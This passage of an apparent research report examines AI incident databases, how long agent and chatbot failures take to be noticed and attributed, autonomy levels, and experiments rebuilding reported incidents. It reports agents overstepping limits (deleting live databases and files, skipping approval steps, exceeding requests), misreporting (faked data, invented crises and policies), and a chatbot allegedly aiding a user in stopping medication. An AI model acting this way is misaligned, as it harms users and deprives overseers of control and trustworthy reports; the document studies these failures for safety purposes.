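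Horizon was a conventional accounting system that the UK Post Office used from 1999, although Bajaj calls the incident an AI failure. Its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The shortfalls were visible, since they were the grounds for the prosecutions, but for years the Post Office trusted the software's figures and blamed the people running the branches. Much of the delay was therefore in identifying the software as the cause. No known agent failure has lasted nearly as long, but agents have not been in use long enough for one to do so.

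A larger sample would still miss failures that nobody has found. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models, argues that most companies have no way to notice silent failures. Wu suggests that every incident report should record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Researchers could then compare agents with other software without reconstructing the dates from lawsuits.

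### Why harm from text can surface late

How soon a chatbot's bad advice does harm depends on when somebody follows it. Moffatt bought a ticket the same day. Other people act gradually. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* describes a complaint over the death of Bowen Wan, who reduced her daily dose of the drug from 400 milligrams to zero. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her do it. As of late October 2026, no court had tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death. If the claim is right, the action delay includes both the period of the reduction and the time from then until the harm.

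Harm from a chatbot's text is also hard to trace because an airline's sales records, a court's files or a patient's medical notes show what a person did, but usually not that a chatbot suggested it. The conversation may survive in the user's account, but an investigator has to know it exists and get access to it. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, Railway's records contained the request that deleted the data, with the token the agent had used.

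Other influences also affect the person who acts on a chatbot's answers. Moffatt had also phoned an Air Canada employee, who gave the approximate bereavement fare. If that employee had said anything about refunds after travel, the tribunal would have had to decide which advice Moffatt relied on. In the lawsuits over mental health, the other possible causes include an illness that began before the chatbot conversations.

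The person reading a chatbot's answers can also prevent the harm altogether, which is a chatbot's main advantage. Wang and colleagues mention a journalist to whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love in 2023. He could close the window, while Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it had happened. Readers probably notice many chatbot errors and move on. The reported cases are those in which this didn't happen, so they make chatbot errors look harder to spot than most are.

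### Agents that also write

Agents can also cause slow, hidden harm, because they write a great deal of text and code, and errors there can go unnoticed for the same reasons that chatbots' errors do. Wu's assistant invented a crisis at Hugging Face and reported it to the user in an ordinary digest, much as the invented cases in *Mata* reached the judge as ordinary citations. At least one flaw in an agent's code stayed in place for more than a year.

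The kind of output seems to explain the detection delay in these cases better than the system's autonomy does. People notice a missing database quickly whether an engineer or an agent deleted it, but they can overlook a false reference whoever wrote it. If an agent had written Deloitte's report and published it without anyone reading it first, the academic would have found the same false references, perhaps on the same day.

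Autonomy could still delay discovery by removing a reader who would have caught the error. The length of the delay depends on how carefully that reader checks. Staff at Deloitte reviewed the AI's citations and missed some of the false ones, and the lawyers in *Mata* did not verify theirs at all. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people whose job is to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. Replacing such a reader with an agent adds little delay, but an agent could add a lot if it replaces a careful reader or passes its text straight to another program that acts on it.

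## What incident databases record about agents and what they leave out

Court rulings and company records gave good dates for a handful of chatbot and software failures. Public incident databases hold thousands of cases, but agents are hard to identify in them, and an entry usually gives only one date for the event. The databases could settle much of the dispute about agents if each entry recorded whether an agent was involved, when it acted, when the harm took effect, and when somebody noticed and explained it.

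### How four databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. By about May 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the contents depend a good deal on what a small group of people read. Editors then apply the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An event qualifies only if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors add any later article, lawsuit or official inquiry about the same event to the existing entry.

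AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to choose and describe its cases. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It had 2,249 records in June 2026, compared with 1,505 in the AI Incident Database, because it also accepts controversies and cases involving ordinary algorithms.

The OECD's monitor is automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

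1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening.
2. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
4. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

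The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become separate entries, which is a particular problem when harm comes to light slowly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

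The fourth database, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, takes all its entries from the AI Incident Database and classifies them by type of risk, cause and severity. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet does the classifying. The tracker can make the entries easier to compare, but anything missing from the AI Incident Database is also missing from the tracker.

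### Finding the agents

| Database | Who classifies entries | Date of the event | How it marks an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors | One date | "AI agent systems" tag |
| AIAAIC | Curators | Year only, as of 2022 | "Agentic" tag |
| OECD monitor | Language models | Date of the news event | No field for agents |
| MIT tracker | Language model | Taken from the AI Incident Database | No category for agents |

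The AI Incident Database has the most careful definition of an agent. Editors should use its agent tag when the evidence shows that a system carried out several consequential steps through tools, permissions or outside systems. Access to tools is not enough, and neither is a company calling its product an agent. But Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to add missing system tags when revising old entries, so a rise in tagged incidents could come partly from more thorough tagging.

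In the OECD monitor, a researcher has to guess whether a system was an agent from the labels for its task. The PocketOS entry is labelled "content generation" and "goal-driven organisation". *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* is labelled "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots". In both incidents a coding agent deleted a live database, but a search for chatbots would miss the PocketOS entry.

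Wang and colleagues had to search for the names of 98 agent products, for the "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in titles to build their collection of 695 incidents. They checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those it should have found. Their definition of an agent also included many chatbots.

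Which incidents a search finds also depends on the database. Of 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title, only six described the same incidents. Part of the mismatch may come from the titles, since the same incident can be listed under "agent" in one database and under a product name in the other.

### PocketOS in two databases

The deletion at PocketOS is a good test because both the user and the hosting company published detailed accounts of it. The AI Incident Database and the OECD recorded it as follows:

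| Field | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 April 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Harm | Deleted database and backups, disrupted business | Economic or property, reputational |
| Parties harmed | PocketOS, its customers, car rental businesses | Business, consumers |
| Developers | Cursor, Anysphere, Anthropic | No separate field |
| Deployers | PocketOS and Jer Crane | No separate field |
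| Category | Lack of capability or robustness | Safety, robustness and digital security |
| Date of discovery | None | None |
| Date of attribution | None | None |

These fields are not enough to calculate any of the three delays. The headlines and summaries mention nine seconds, which is the action delay, but neither database stores it as a number. The two databases' dates are three days apart. That is how long the news took to spread, and it is more than 400 times as long as Crane took to notice, which was ten minutes or less.

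The MIT classification on the AI Incident Database's page has a "timing" field, which records the stage of a system's life cycle. For PocketOS it reads "post-deployment", as it would for a failure that took ten years to surface. The classification also lists "AI" as the main cause, as it does for Amazon's Kiro outage. For PocketOS, this leaves out the powerful token and Railway's lack of a delay on deletions.

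Databases can also omit later developments. The AI Incident Database mentions that Railway helped recover PocketOS's data, but the OECD's summary doesn't, probably because the OECD's models write each summary when they add the event. The OECD's entry for Replit refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The OECD's monitor also places PocketOS in the real estate industry, perhaps because a model misclassified the word "rental".

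The AI Incident Database also gives each incident only one date, which is a problem for slow harm. Editors should use the date of the harmful event, or the date when an ongoing harm began. If they cannot establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of an article. The harms that are hardest to date are therefore the most likely to get a date from after their discovery, so the entry no longer shows the delay. Editors can explain their choice in a chronology note but don't have to. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the dates of an incident, its discovery and its publication may be years apart.

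### A registry made for agents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue specifically for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. After they merged duplicates, 602 candidates became 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation from it.

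The registry separates realised harm from harm that somebody only showed to be possible. It also records how each event became public, and this turns out to predict the outcome almost perfectly:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
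| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, rather than being attacked or giving advice that a person followed. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share depends on how many laboratory findings the registry includes, so it doesn't measure how often agent failures hurt people. One independent security site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

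The 92 failures without an attacker are the closest match to the deletions and purchases described earlier, but only 38 of them are among the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Another 44 involve physical machines, such as vehicles, that do not use generative AI. Of the 38, 34 caused realised harm. These cases are useful because many security tests leave out failures without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, involved an attacker's hidden instruction.

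### Why realised harm rises with autonomy

In the registry, the share of records with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues reject this rise as proof that autonomy makes agents more dangerous, and their counts in the table below support them. "Real events" are attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, and "research findings" are disclosed flaws and demonstrations.

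| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Realised harm | Share that were real events | Harm among real events | Harm among research findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for important steps | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

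At every level of autonomy, most real events in the registry caused harm and hardly any research findings did. Assistants are listed mainly because researchers found flaws in them, while more than half of the fully autonomous systems are listed because something happened in use. The share of entries at each level that involve harm therefore closely follows the share that are real events.

A standard check is to calculate what each level's share would be if all four levels had the same mix of sources. When Kumar and colleagues did this for the whole catalogue, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. They put little weight on the exact numbers because each rate for real events in the approval group depends on one or two records.

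The adjustment doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents caused more harm in use, more of them would enter the registry through real events, and giving every autonomy level the same share of real events would remove that difference. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would need comparable systems at each level and a count of how often people used them, and the registry has neither. The figures also show only whether harm occurred, not how long it took to appear.

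### Fields that stay empty

Kumar and colleagues designed fields for many of the details that the general databases lack, but public sources often don't contain the information needed to fill them in. In 390 of the 487 records, the source does not indicate whether a safeguard held. The tools the agent could use are unknown in all 487. The registry also has too little information to analyse the agent's authority, the size of financial losses, or whether anyone could undo the damage. None of the fields described in the paper records the time of discovery or attribution.

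The curators marked who acted as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the total. Leaving those records out hardly changed the share with realised harm. Every record has a supporting quotation, but a quotation only shows that somebody made a claim, and the claim may still be wrong.

The authors also disclose a commercial interest. They work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and the public version of their database is Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, on an agent-security vendor's website. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous. However, the paper argues at length against the alarming reading of its own 54% figure, which runs counter to that interest. There is also no independent measure of agreement on the labels, because one person made or settled the original ones and a second checked them while able to see the first person's answers.

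### The missing denominator

To find out how often agents cause harm, we would have to divide the number of harmful events by the number of opportunities for harm. Incident databases include only some of the harmful events and don't count the opportunities. The number of recorded incidents can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested in them.

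Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77, including duplicates. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues put only about 59% probability on their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

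Self-driving cars allow a better check because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those collisions with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and allowing for publication delays of up to six months did not improve it much. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The two sources do not cover exactly the same events, since the database includes Teslas and some cars outside California, but using the database to find the months with the most collisions would still have been little better than guessing.

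Agents have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven for cars. To calculate an incident rate, we would need to know how many sessions agents complete, and preferably how many of those give the agent permission to delete data or spend money. A count of sessions alone would not be enough, because one session may be a two-line edit and another a week of unattended work.

Delay is easier to study in one respect, because measuring how late harm appears after an agent fails requires only a fair sample of failures, not a count of successful sessions. But a public database is not a fair sample, because the length of the delay affects whether a failure gets into it.

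### How a record can look fast

Because of how incidents get reported, fewer slow harms than sudden ones reach public databases. Companies may also not report incidents, since a record that helps engineers prevent accidents can expose the company to product liability (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

Suppose agents cause 100 fast harms and 100 slow ones, and a database records half of the fast harms but only 5% of the slow ones. The database then contains 50 fast harms and 5 slow ones, so about 91% of its entries are fast harms, even though agents caused equal numbers of each.

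In general, the ratio in the record is the true ratio multiplied by the difference in reporting:

recorded fast / recorded slow = (true fast / true slow) × (reporting rate for fast / reporting rate for slow)

Here that is 1 × (50% / 5%) = 10. A researcher who knew the two reporting rates could divide by 10 and recover the true ratio, but nobody knows them for agents. The same 55 entries are compatible with very different amounts of slow harm:

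| Share of slow harms reported | Slow entries | Slow harms that really happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 100 |
| 1% | 5 | 500 |

In the last row, slow harms outnumber the 100 fast ones by five to one, and the database looks exactly as it did before.

Comparing agents with chatbots would avoid the problem if the filter affected both equally. Mengesha and colleagues argue similarly that stable biases largely cancel out when two time periods are compared. But suppose chatbots also cause 100 fast and 100 slow harms, and 20% of their slow harms become public because families go to court. Their record would contain 50 fast harms and 20 slow ones, so 71% of it would be fast, compared with 91% for agents. Agents would seem to cause faster harm than chatbots even though both caused the same mix of fast and slow harms.

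### Consequences for the three readings

The rise to 54% is not evidence for the agency interpretation, because a change in the mix of sources can produce the whole pattern. The shortage of slow agent failures in the databases is not evidence against that interpretation either.

The comparison with California's collision reports is good evidence for one part of the visibility reading, that a public database can be a poor guide to what happens in use. The further claim that agents' failures are really no slower to surface than those of other systems still rests on other sources, such as the change histories of open-source projects.

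The empty fields weaken the configuration reading most, because it depends on details of permissions, approvals and reversibility. Databases also tend to omit cases in which a good configuration worked. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a problem that a built-in safeguard stops as designed usually doesn't count as a near miss. If Operator had asked Fowler to confirm the egg order and he had refused, there would be no entry. Researchers can therefore find failed checkpoints in the database but can't compare them with successful ones.

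### Fields that would make delay measurable

Researchers could calculate the delays for recorded incidents if databases added four fields: the time of the act and of its effect, the time of discovery, the time of attribution, and who noticed. Editors could fill in all four for PocketOS, at least approximately, from Crane's public account. The attribution field should specify whether it refers to the system, the cause or the responsible party. Each field also needs an "unknown" option and a link to its source, as Kumar and colleagues provide for other details. Otherwise editors might fill gaps with the date of the first news story, and the new fields would repeat the present confusion.

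This work would not be entirely new. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of incident databases, lists a beginning date, an ending date and a level of autonomy among the AI Incident Database's fields. The PocketOS page shows none of these, only a single date and the MIT classification. McGregor has since named common data fields as a task for NIST, the American standards agency. Legal reporting requirements could also supply dates that journalists never learn.

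Wu also suggested a field for who noticed the failure, which may be the most useful of the four because it would also give some information about the filter. If users or their own monitoring had discovered almost every recorded agent failure, and outsiders almost none, researchers would have a reason to look for harm to outsiders like the removed gym member. They would have to look outside the databases, for instance in the complaints a company receives or in a random sample of its agents' completed tasks.

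## Documented failures compared at low and high autonomy

Incident databases rarely record how much an AI system did on its own, so comparing failures by autonomy means reading the underlying reports and judging each case. Wang and colleagues did this for 695 incidents, in the most direct comparison available. In their collection, failures at high autonomy look fast and hard to stop more than slow and hidden. The documented cases probably were fast, but the shortage of hidden failures could easily result from how incidents reach the databases.

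### How 3,754 records became 695 incidents

On 17 June 2026 the researchers copied AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records. They then narrowed these down:

1. They searched for agent products, agent tags and words in titles, which produced 979 records.
2. They removed 29 duplicates, leaving 950.
3. They checked the 950 against the original news reports and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not involve an agent as they defined it and 52 involved no actual failure or harm. In the other 68, the failure did not arise between the system and the people who used or encountered it (a dispute over training data, for example).

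The remaining 695 include chatbots, voice assistants, image generators and cars, because the definition of an agent was broad.

Two of the researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents, a fifth of the total. Their agreement on autonomy was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.95. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure and was 0.80 for undetected failures. They divided the other 556 incidents between them, so most of the labels reflect only one person's judgment.

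### Where the line between low and high autonomy falls

Of the 695 incidents, 453 (65%) were classified as low autonomy, where a person took part at every step, and 242 (35%) as high autonomy, where the system led.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide autonomy more finely, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They imagine asking one agent, with a fixed model and tools, to explain the economic impact of generative AI. A user who is the operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. If the user is a consultant instead, the agent makes the plan and asks for comments. The developer can choose either design, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy.

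OpenAI's Operator can count as low or high autonomy depending on what its user is doing at the time. Feng and colleagues class it as a system that collaborates with its user, which would normally put it in the low band. Wang and colleagues use its egg purchase as an example of high autonomy, because they judged each case by the role people held when the failure occurred, and its user, Fowler, had walked away from his computer. This rule is sensible for studying failures, but it puts a system in the high band when nobody is watching, which is also when a mistake is hardest to stop.

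A few other placements are odd. Before a darts championship final took place, Apple's software sent a notification that a player had won the title. The researchers put this in the low-autonomy band, although no person was involved between the writing and the sending. They use GitHub Copilot's copying of open-source code as a high-autonomy example, although they describe a developer accepting its suggestions. The strong agreement between the two coders shows that they applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule puts every system in the right band.

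The databases have little data for dividing incidents more finely by autonomy. The AI Incident Database has an optional classification, described in its *CSETv1 Charts*, with three levels: the system acts without human oversight, acts while a person watches and can override it, or only makes suggestions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 incidents had this classification. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that neither database records autonomy.

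### Twelve types of failure

The paper gives the number of incidents of each type in each band. Because the low-autonomy band is almost twice as large (453 incidents, compared with 242 at high autonomy), the percentages below are each count divided by the size of its band. For example, 22 low-autonomy incidents and 20 high-autonomy incidents had no effective repair, which is 5% and 8% of their bands. Undetected failures numbered 114 at low autonomy (25%) and 38 at high autonomy (16%).

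| Type of failure | What went wrong | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene | People could see the failure but could not stop it before it took effect | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Overextended authority | Access granted for one purpose carried over to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
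| Limited visibility | Users could not tell what the system was doing or had done | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| No effective repair | Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Failed intervention | Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and it did not work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Boundary violation | The system did more than the user had asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
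| Unclear role | People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acted | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Behavioural drift | Behaviour moved away from its purpose over repeated use | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Dependency | People came to rely on the system for support or judgement | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |
| Undetected failure | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
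| Unclear provenance | People could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |

The columns add up to more than 100% because incidents have about 1.6 types of failure on average. Wang and colleagues use these differences only to describe which failures became public, not to estimate how common any failure is in use.

### Fast, hard to stop and sometimes hidden

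Having too little time to intervene shows the largest increase at high autonomy, at 22% compared with 1% at low autonomy. The paper's examples include the deletion at PocketOS. In these failures, the action delay is too short for anyone to step in.

Some high-autonomy failures continued after people noticed them. A bot at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and each new trip added to the cost.

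Undetected failures make up a larger share of the low-autonomy band than of the high-autonomy band. In the low band, the error was usually in a finished output that looked correct, such as the invented sources in Deloitte's report. This fits the other evidence that false text is easy to overlook, whoever produces it. The category doesn't measure duration, so an error that someone noticed a minute after it caused harm counts the same as one that lasted a year.

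The paper's main high-autonomy example of an undetected failure also needs correcting. It merges two separate Lovable cases and says that more than 170 apps shipped with the backwards access check that Khan found in only one. This makes it look as if an agent had repeated one hidden mistake more than 170 times.

In 2020 a bot running on the language model GPT-3 posted on Reddit for about a week, and readers thought a person had written its hundreds of comments. An engineer eventually identified it. The paper uses this as an example of an unclear role, but it also shows slow detection. Limited visibility was about twice as common in the high-autonomy band as in the low one, which suggests that users found it harder to see what those systems were doing, although each band had only 19 cases.

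Unclear provenance is a poor measure of how hard harm is to trace. It mostly concerns where a text or image came from, as when ChatGPT invented articles and attributed them to the Guardian. A reader may be wrong about who wrote such an article even when ChatGPT is easy to identify as the cause.

A sudden failure can also have a cause that developed slowly. Overextended authority was three times as common in the high-autonomy band, and it often begins with access that someone granted long before. The driver in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash had used the car's Autopilot system regularly for months, and the habit he formed made the crash possible. During the 37 minutes the system was on, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds.

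### Why the pattern may mislead

The difference in time to intervene follows partly from the definitions. A person who takes part in every step nearly always has a chance to stop the system, so a lack of time can hardly occur at low autonomy. The contrast between 1% at low autonomy and 22% at high autonomy is therefore less surprising than it looks, but the 22% still shows that a lack of time was a common problem in the high band.

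Car incidents may also make failures in the high-autonomy band look faster, since a crash does harm immediately. Wang and colleagues do not say how many car incidents they included, but the AI Incident Database's *Tesla* page lists about 40 that involve the company's driving software. If all 40 were in the high band and counted as leaving no time to intervene, removing them would lower the share of such failures to 14 of 202, or 7%, which is still well above 1%. Excluding other companies' cars could lower it further. Removing the same 40 would raise the share of undetected failures only from 16% to 19%, even if none of them had counted as undetected.

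The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. The change from old voice assistants to new language models may therefore explain some of the difference between low- and high-autonomy incidents. Recent agents have also had less time to produce failures that take years to surface.

Slow failures by agents are probably underreported, too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that reporting favours harm that is sudden or that can lead to a lawsuit. Lawsuits have revealed some of the slow harm from chatbots, including the case of a 14-year-old boy who died after ten months of growing attachment to a Character.AI companion. An employee who gradually loses a skill by delegating work to an agent has no similar reason to sue. This could explain much of the difference in dependency between chatbots (11%) and agents (2%).

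The difference in undetected failures would have disappeared if just 31 more such incidents at high autonomy had become public. The share would then have been 69 of 273, or 25%, the same as at low autonomy. The researchers' search alone missed an estimated 228 incidents in the two databases, though most of those may have been at low autonomy.

Several likely candidates for this collection became public only after June, including the hijacking of the German wiki and the access to the Medicare portal. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, many of them not yet public. Most were not known to have caused harm and some came from deliberate tests, so only a fraction would belong here.

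Even a published case may lack the dates needed to measure a delay. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) report in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and that the company declined to say when the agents posted them.

The list of failure types may also be biased. The researchers developed it from a random sample of 200 incidents, then revised it over more than sixteen rounds. If the sample matched the full collection, about 130 of those incidents were at low autonomy. The researchers acknowledge that a collection made up mainly of autonomous agents might have led to different categories. For example, a category for harm that builds up through many correct-looking actions might have grouped the slow agent failures that are now spread across several rows.

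### Configuration and responsibility

Wang and colleagues base their main conclusion on reading the cases rather than on the percentages. They found that each type of failure tended to take a different form at high autonomy. When chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists, the claim could harm only the person who believed it. When Cursor's support agent signed its replies "Sam" and invented a one-device rule, customers took the rule for company policy, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Both failures involved an unclear role, but the support agent also appeared to have the company's authority.

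They attribute such differences to the configuration, so in their view a better model would not necessarily have prevented the failure. An approval step may not be enough either, because the agent can skip it, the step may not cover the one dangerous operation, or the person approving may stop reading the requests. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person the step was meant to restrain, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon.

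The paper overstates its evidence when it argues that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than whether one happens. All 12 failure types occurred in both autonomy bands, but this does not show that they were equally frequent or damaging. The collection has no count of successful uses, so it cannot show whether lower autonomy prevents failures. It also has no matched cases in which the same model did the same task under two configurations, though the researchers propose such tests.

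They also argue that responsibility becomes harder to locate as autonomy rises. The person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. At the gym in Melbourne, Bird gave the instruction, a stranger lost a place, and only the gym or its software supplier could have fixed that. If the failure was that people couldn't see, stop or undo what the agent did, whoever configured the system shares responsibility with whoever built the model.

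This is a good reason to expect more disputes, but the paper does not measure how long they took to settle. Low autonomy doesn't guarantee a quick answer, since Moffatt waited more than a year for a ruling on what Air Canada's chatbot had said. An agent's configuration can also make responsibility easier to establish if the company records it. A dated entry showing who gave an agent permission to delete a database would identify at least one responsible person, even if nobody could explain why the agent used the permission.

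## Rebuilding reported incidents to test their causes

To test whether part of an agent's setup caused a failure, researchers can give the same model the same task twice, changing only that part. The 695 incidents sorted by autonomy included no such pairs. In ROGUE-AI, a project published in November 2026, Wang, Alam and colleagues built such pairs for 96 reported incidents.

Reading the record of a failed run often isn't enough to find the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly issues a refund. The step that sends the money only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. On a 2025 benchmark, language models that read records of failed runs picked the step that caused the failure about 14% of the time. The method in *FALAT* (2026) did better but still found the exact step in only 46.0% of computer-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted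 ones.

Replaying a recorded run with simulated model outputs can show that a new safeguard blocks the recorded action, but not whether a live model would choose that action again. *Chronicle* (2026) replays six incidents this way.

### From a report to a testable claim

Wang, Alam and colleagues turn each report into a claim with five parts. For the Replit deletion, the parts are:

- **Task:** fix a broken search in a demonstration app.
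- **Environment:** a code repository during a code freeze.
- **Hazard:** tests that use the live database.
- **Action:** running the tests.
- **Harm:** the loss of live records.

The claim is that agents cause the harm more often when the hazard is present. For any one model, the measure is:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

The second rate comes from a matched control, a copy of the environment that keeps whatever makes the action attractive and removes only the hazard. If agents lost records in 30% of runs with a shared database and in 30% with separate ones, the effect would be zero, and something else in the task would have to be causing the losses. Across all the rebuilt incidents, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%), a difference of 17.7 percentage points.

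Before testing any model, the researchers ran a deliberately reckless script in both versions to check that it caused the harm only in the version with the hazard. After each run, a program checked the files and records for harm, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

### The rebuilt Replit incident

In the rebuilt incident, the live database holds 1,206 invented records of executives. The test and live versions share this database, as documented in a file in the repository. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests to check its work, as a careful programmer would, wipes the records. In the control, the tests create their table in a temporary database.

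The models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 6 runs or in 60 later repeats, GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in 3 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in 1 of 3 runs. Most of the losses must therefore have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside the commercial coding tools Codex CLI and Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing.

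In the rebuilt incident, separating the databases prevents the loss, and so does using a model that stops to ask. The shared database and the model's decision were therefore both causes of the harm. This gives some support to both the configuration reading and the agency reading, but the experiment cannot show which cause deserves more blame.

The rebuilt incident also differs from the original because its agent ran a set of tests, while Lemkin's agent ran a command that changes a database's structure to match the code. Either command could reach live data only because the databases were shared, so the experiment is a fair test of the danger of sharing them, but weaker evidence about why the original agent ran its command.

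### How often the harm recurred

After correcting or setting aside the faulty reports among the 253 they had collected, the researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents, each normally consisting of a version with the hazard and at least one control. They reproduced the reported harm in 89% of these, but the five main models account for only part of that figure:

| Stage | Replications that first showed harm | Running total |
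|---|---|---|
| Five main models | 57 | 53% |
| Older or weaker models, with nothing else changed | 23 | 74% |
| After changes such as more turns or a missing product detail | 16 | 89% |
| Never reproduced | 12 | |

Of the first 57 replications, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference from their controls. In 23, harm was too rare to reach significance, and 2 had no control. Most replications had about 15 runs with the hazard, three for each model. If none of those 15 runs caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 20%.

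The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already failed, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. On 63 of the replications, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

The researchers also repeated 15 of the replications many more times with GPT-5.6-luna. Several are based on incidents described earlier:

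| Rebuilt incident | Harm with the hazard | Harm in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
| Lobstar Wilde's transfer | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Inbox deletion | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Kiro deleting and recreating an environment | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Medicare statistics portal | 21 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Cowork deleting files kept in iCloud | 28 of 30 | Not repeated |

In the iCloud case, the computer held only empty placeholders for files stored online. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

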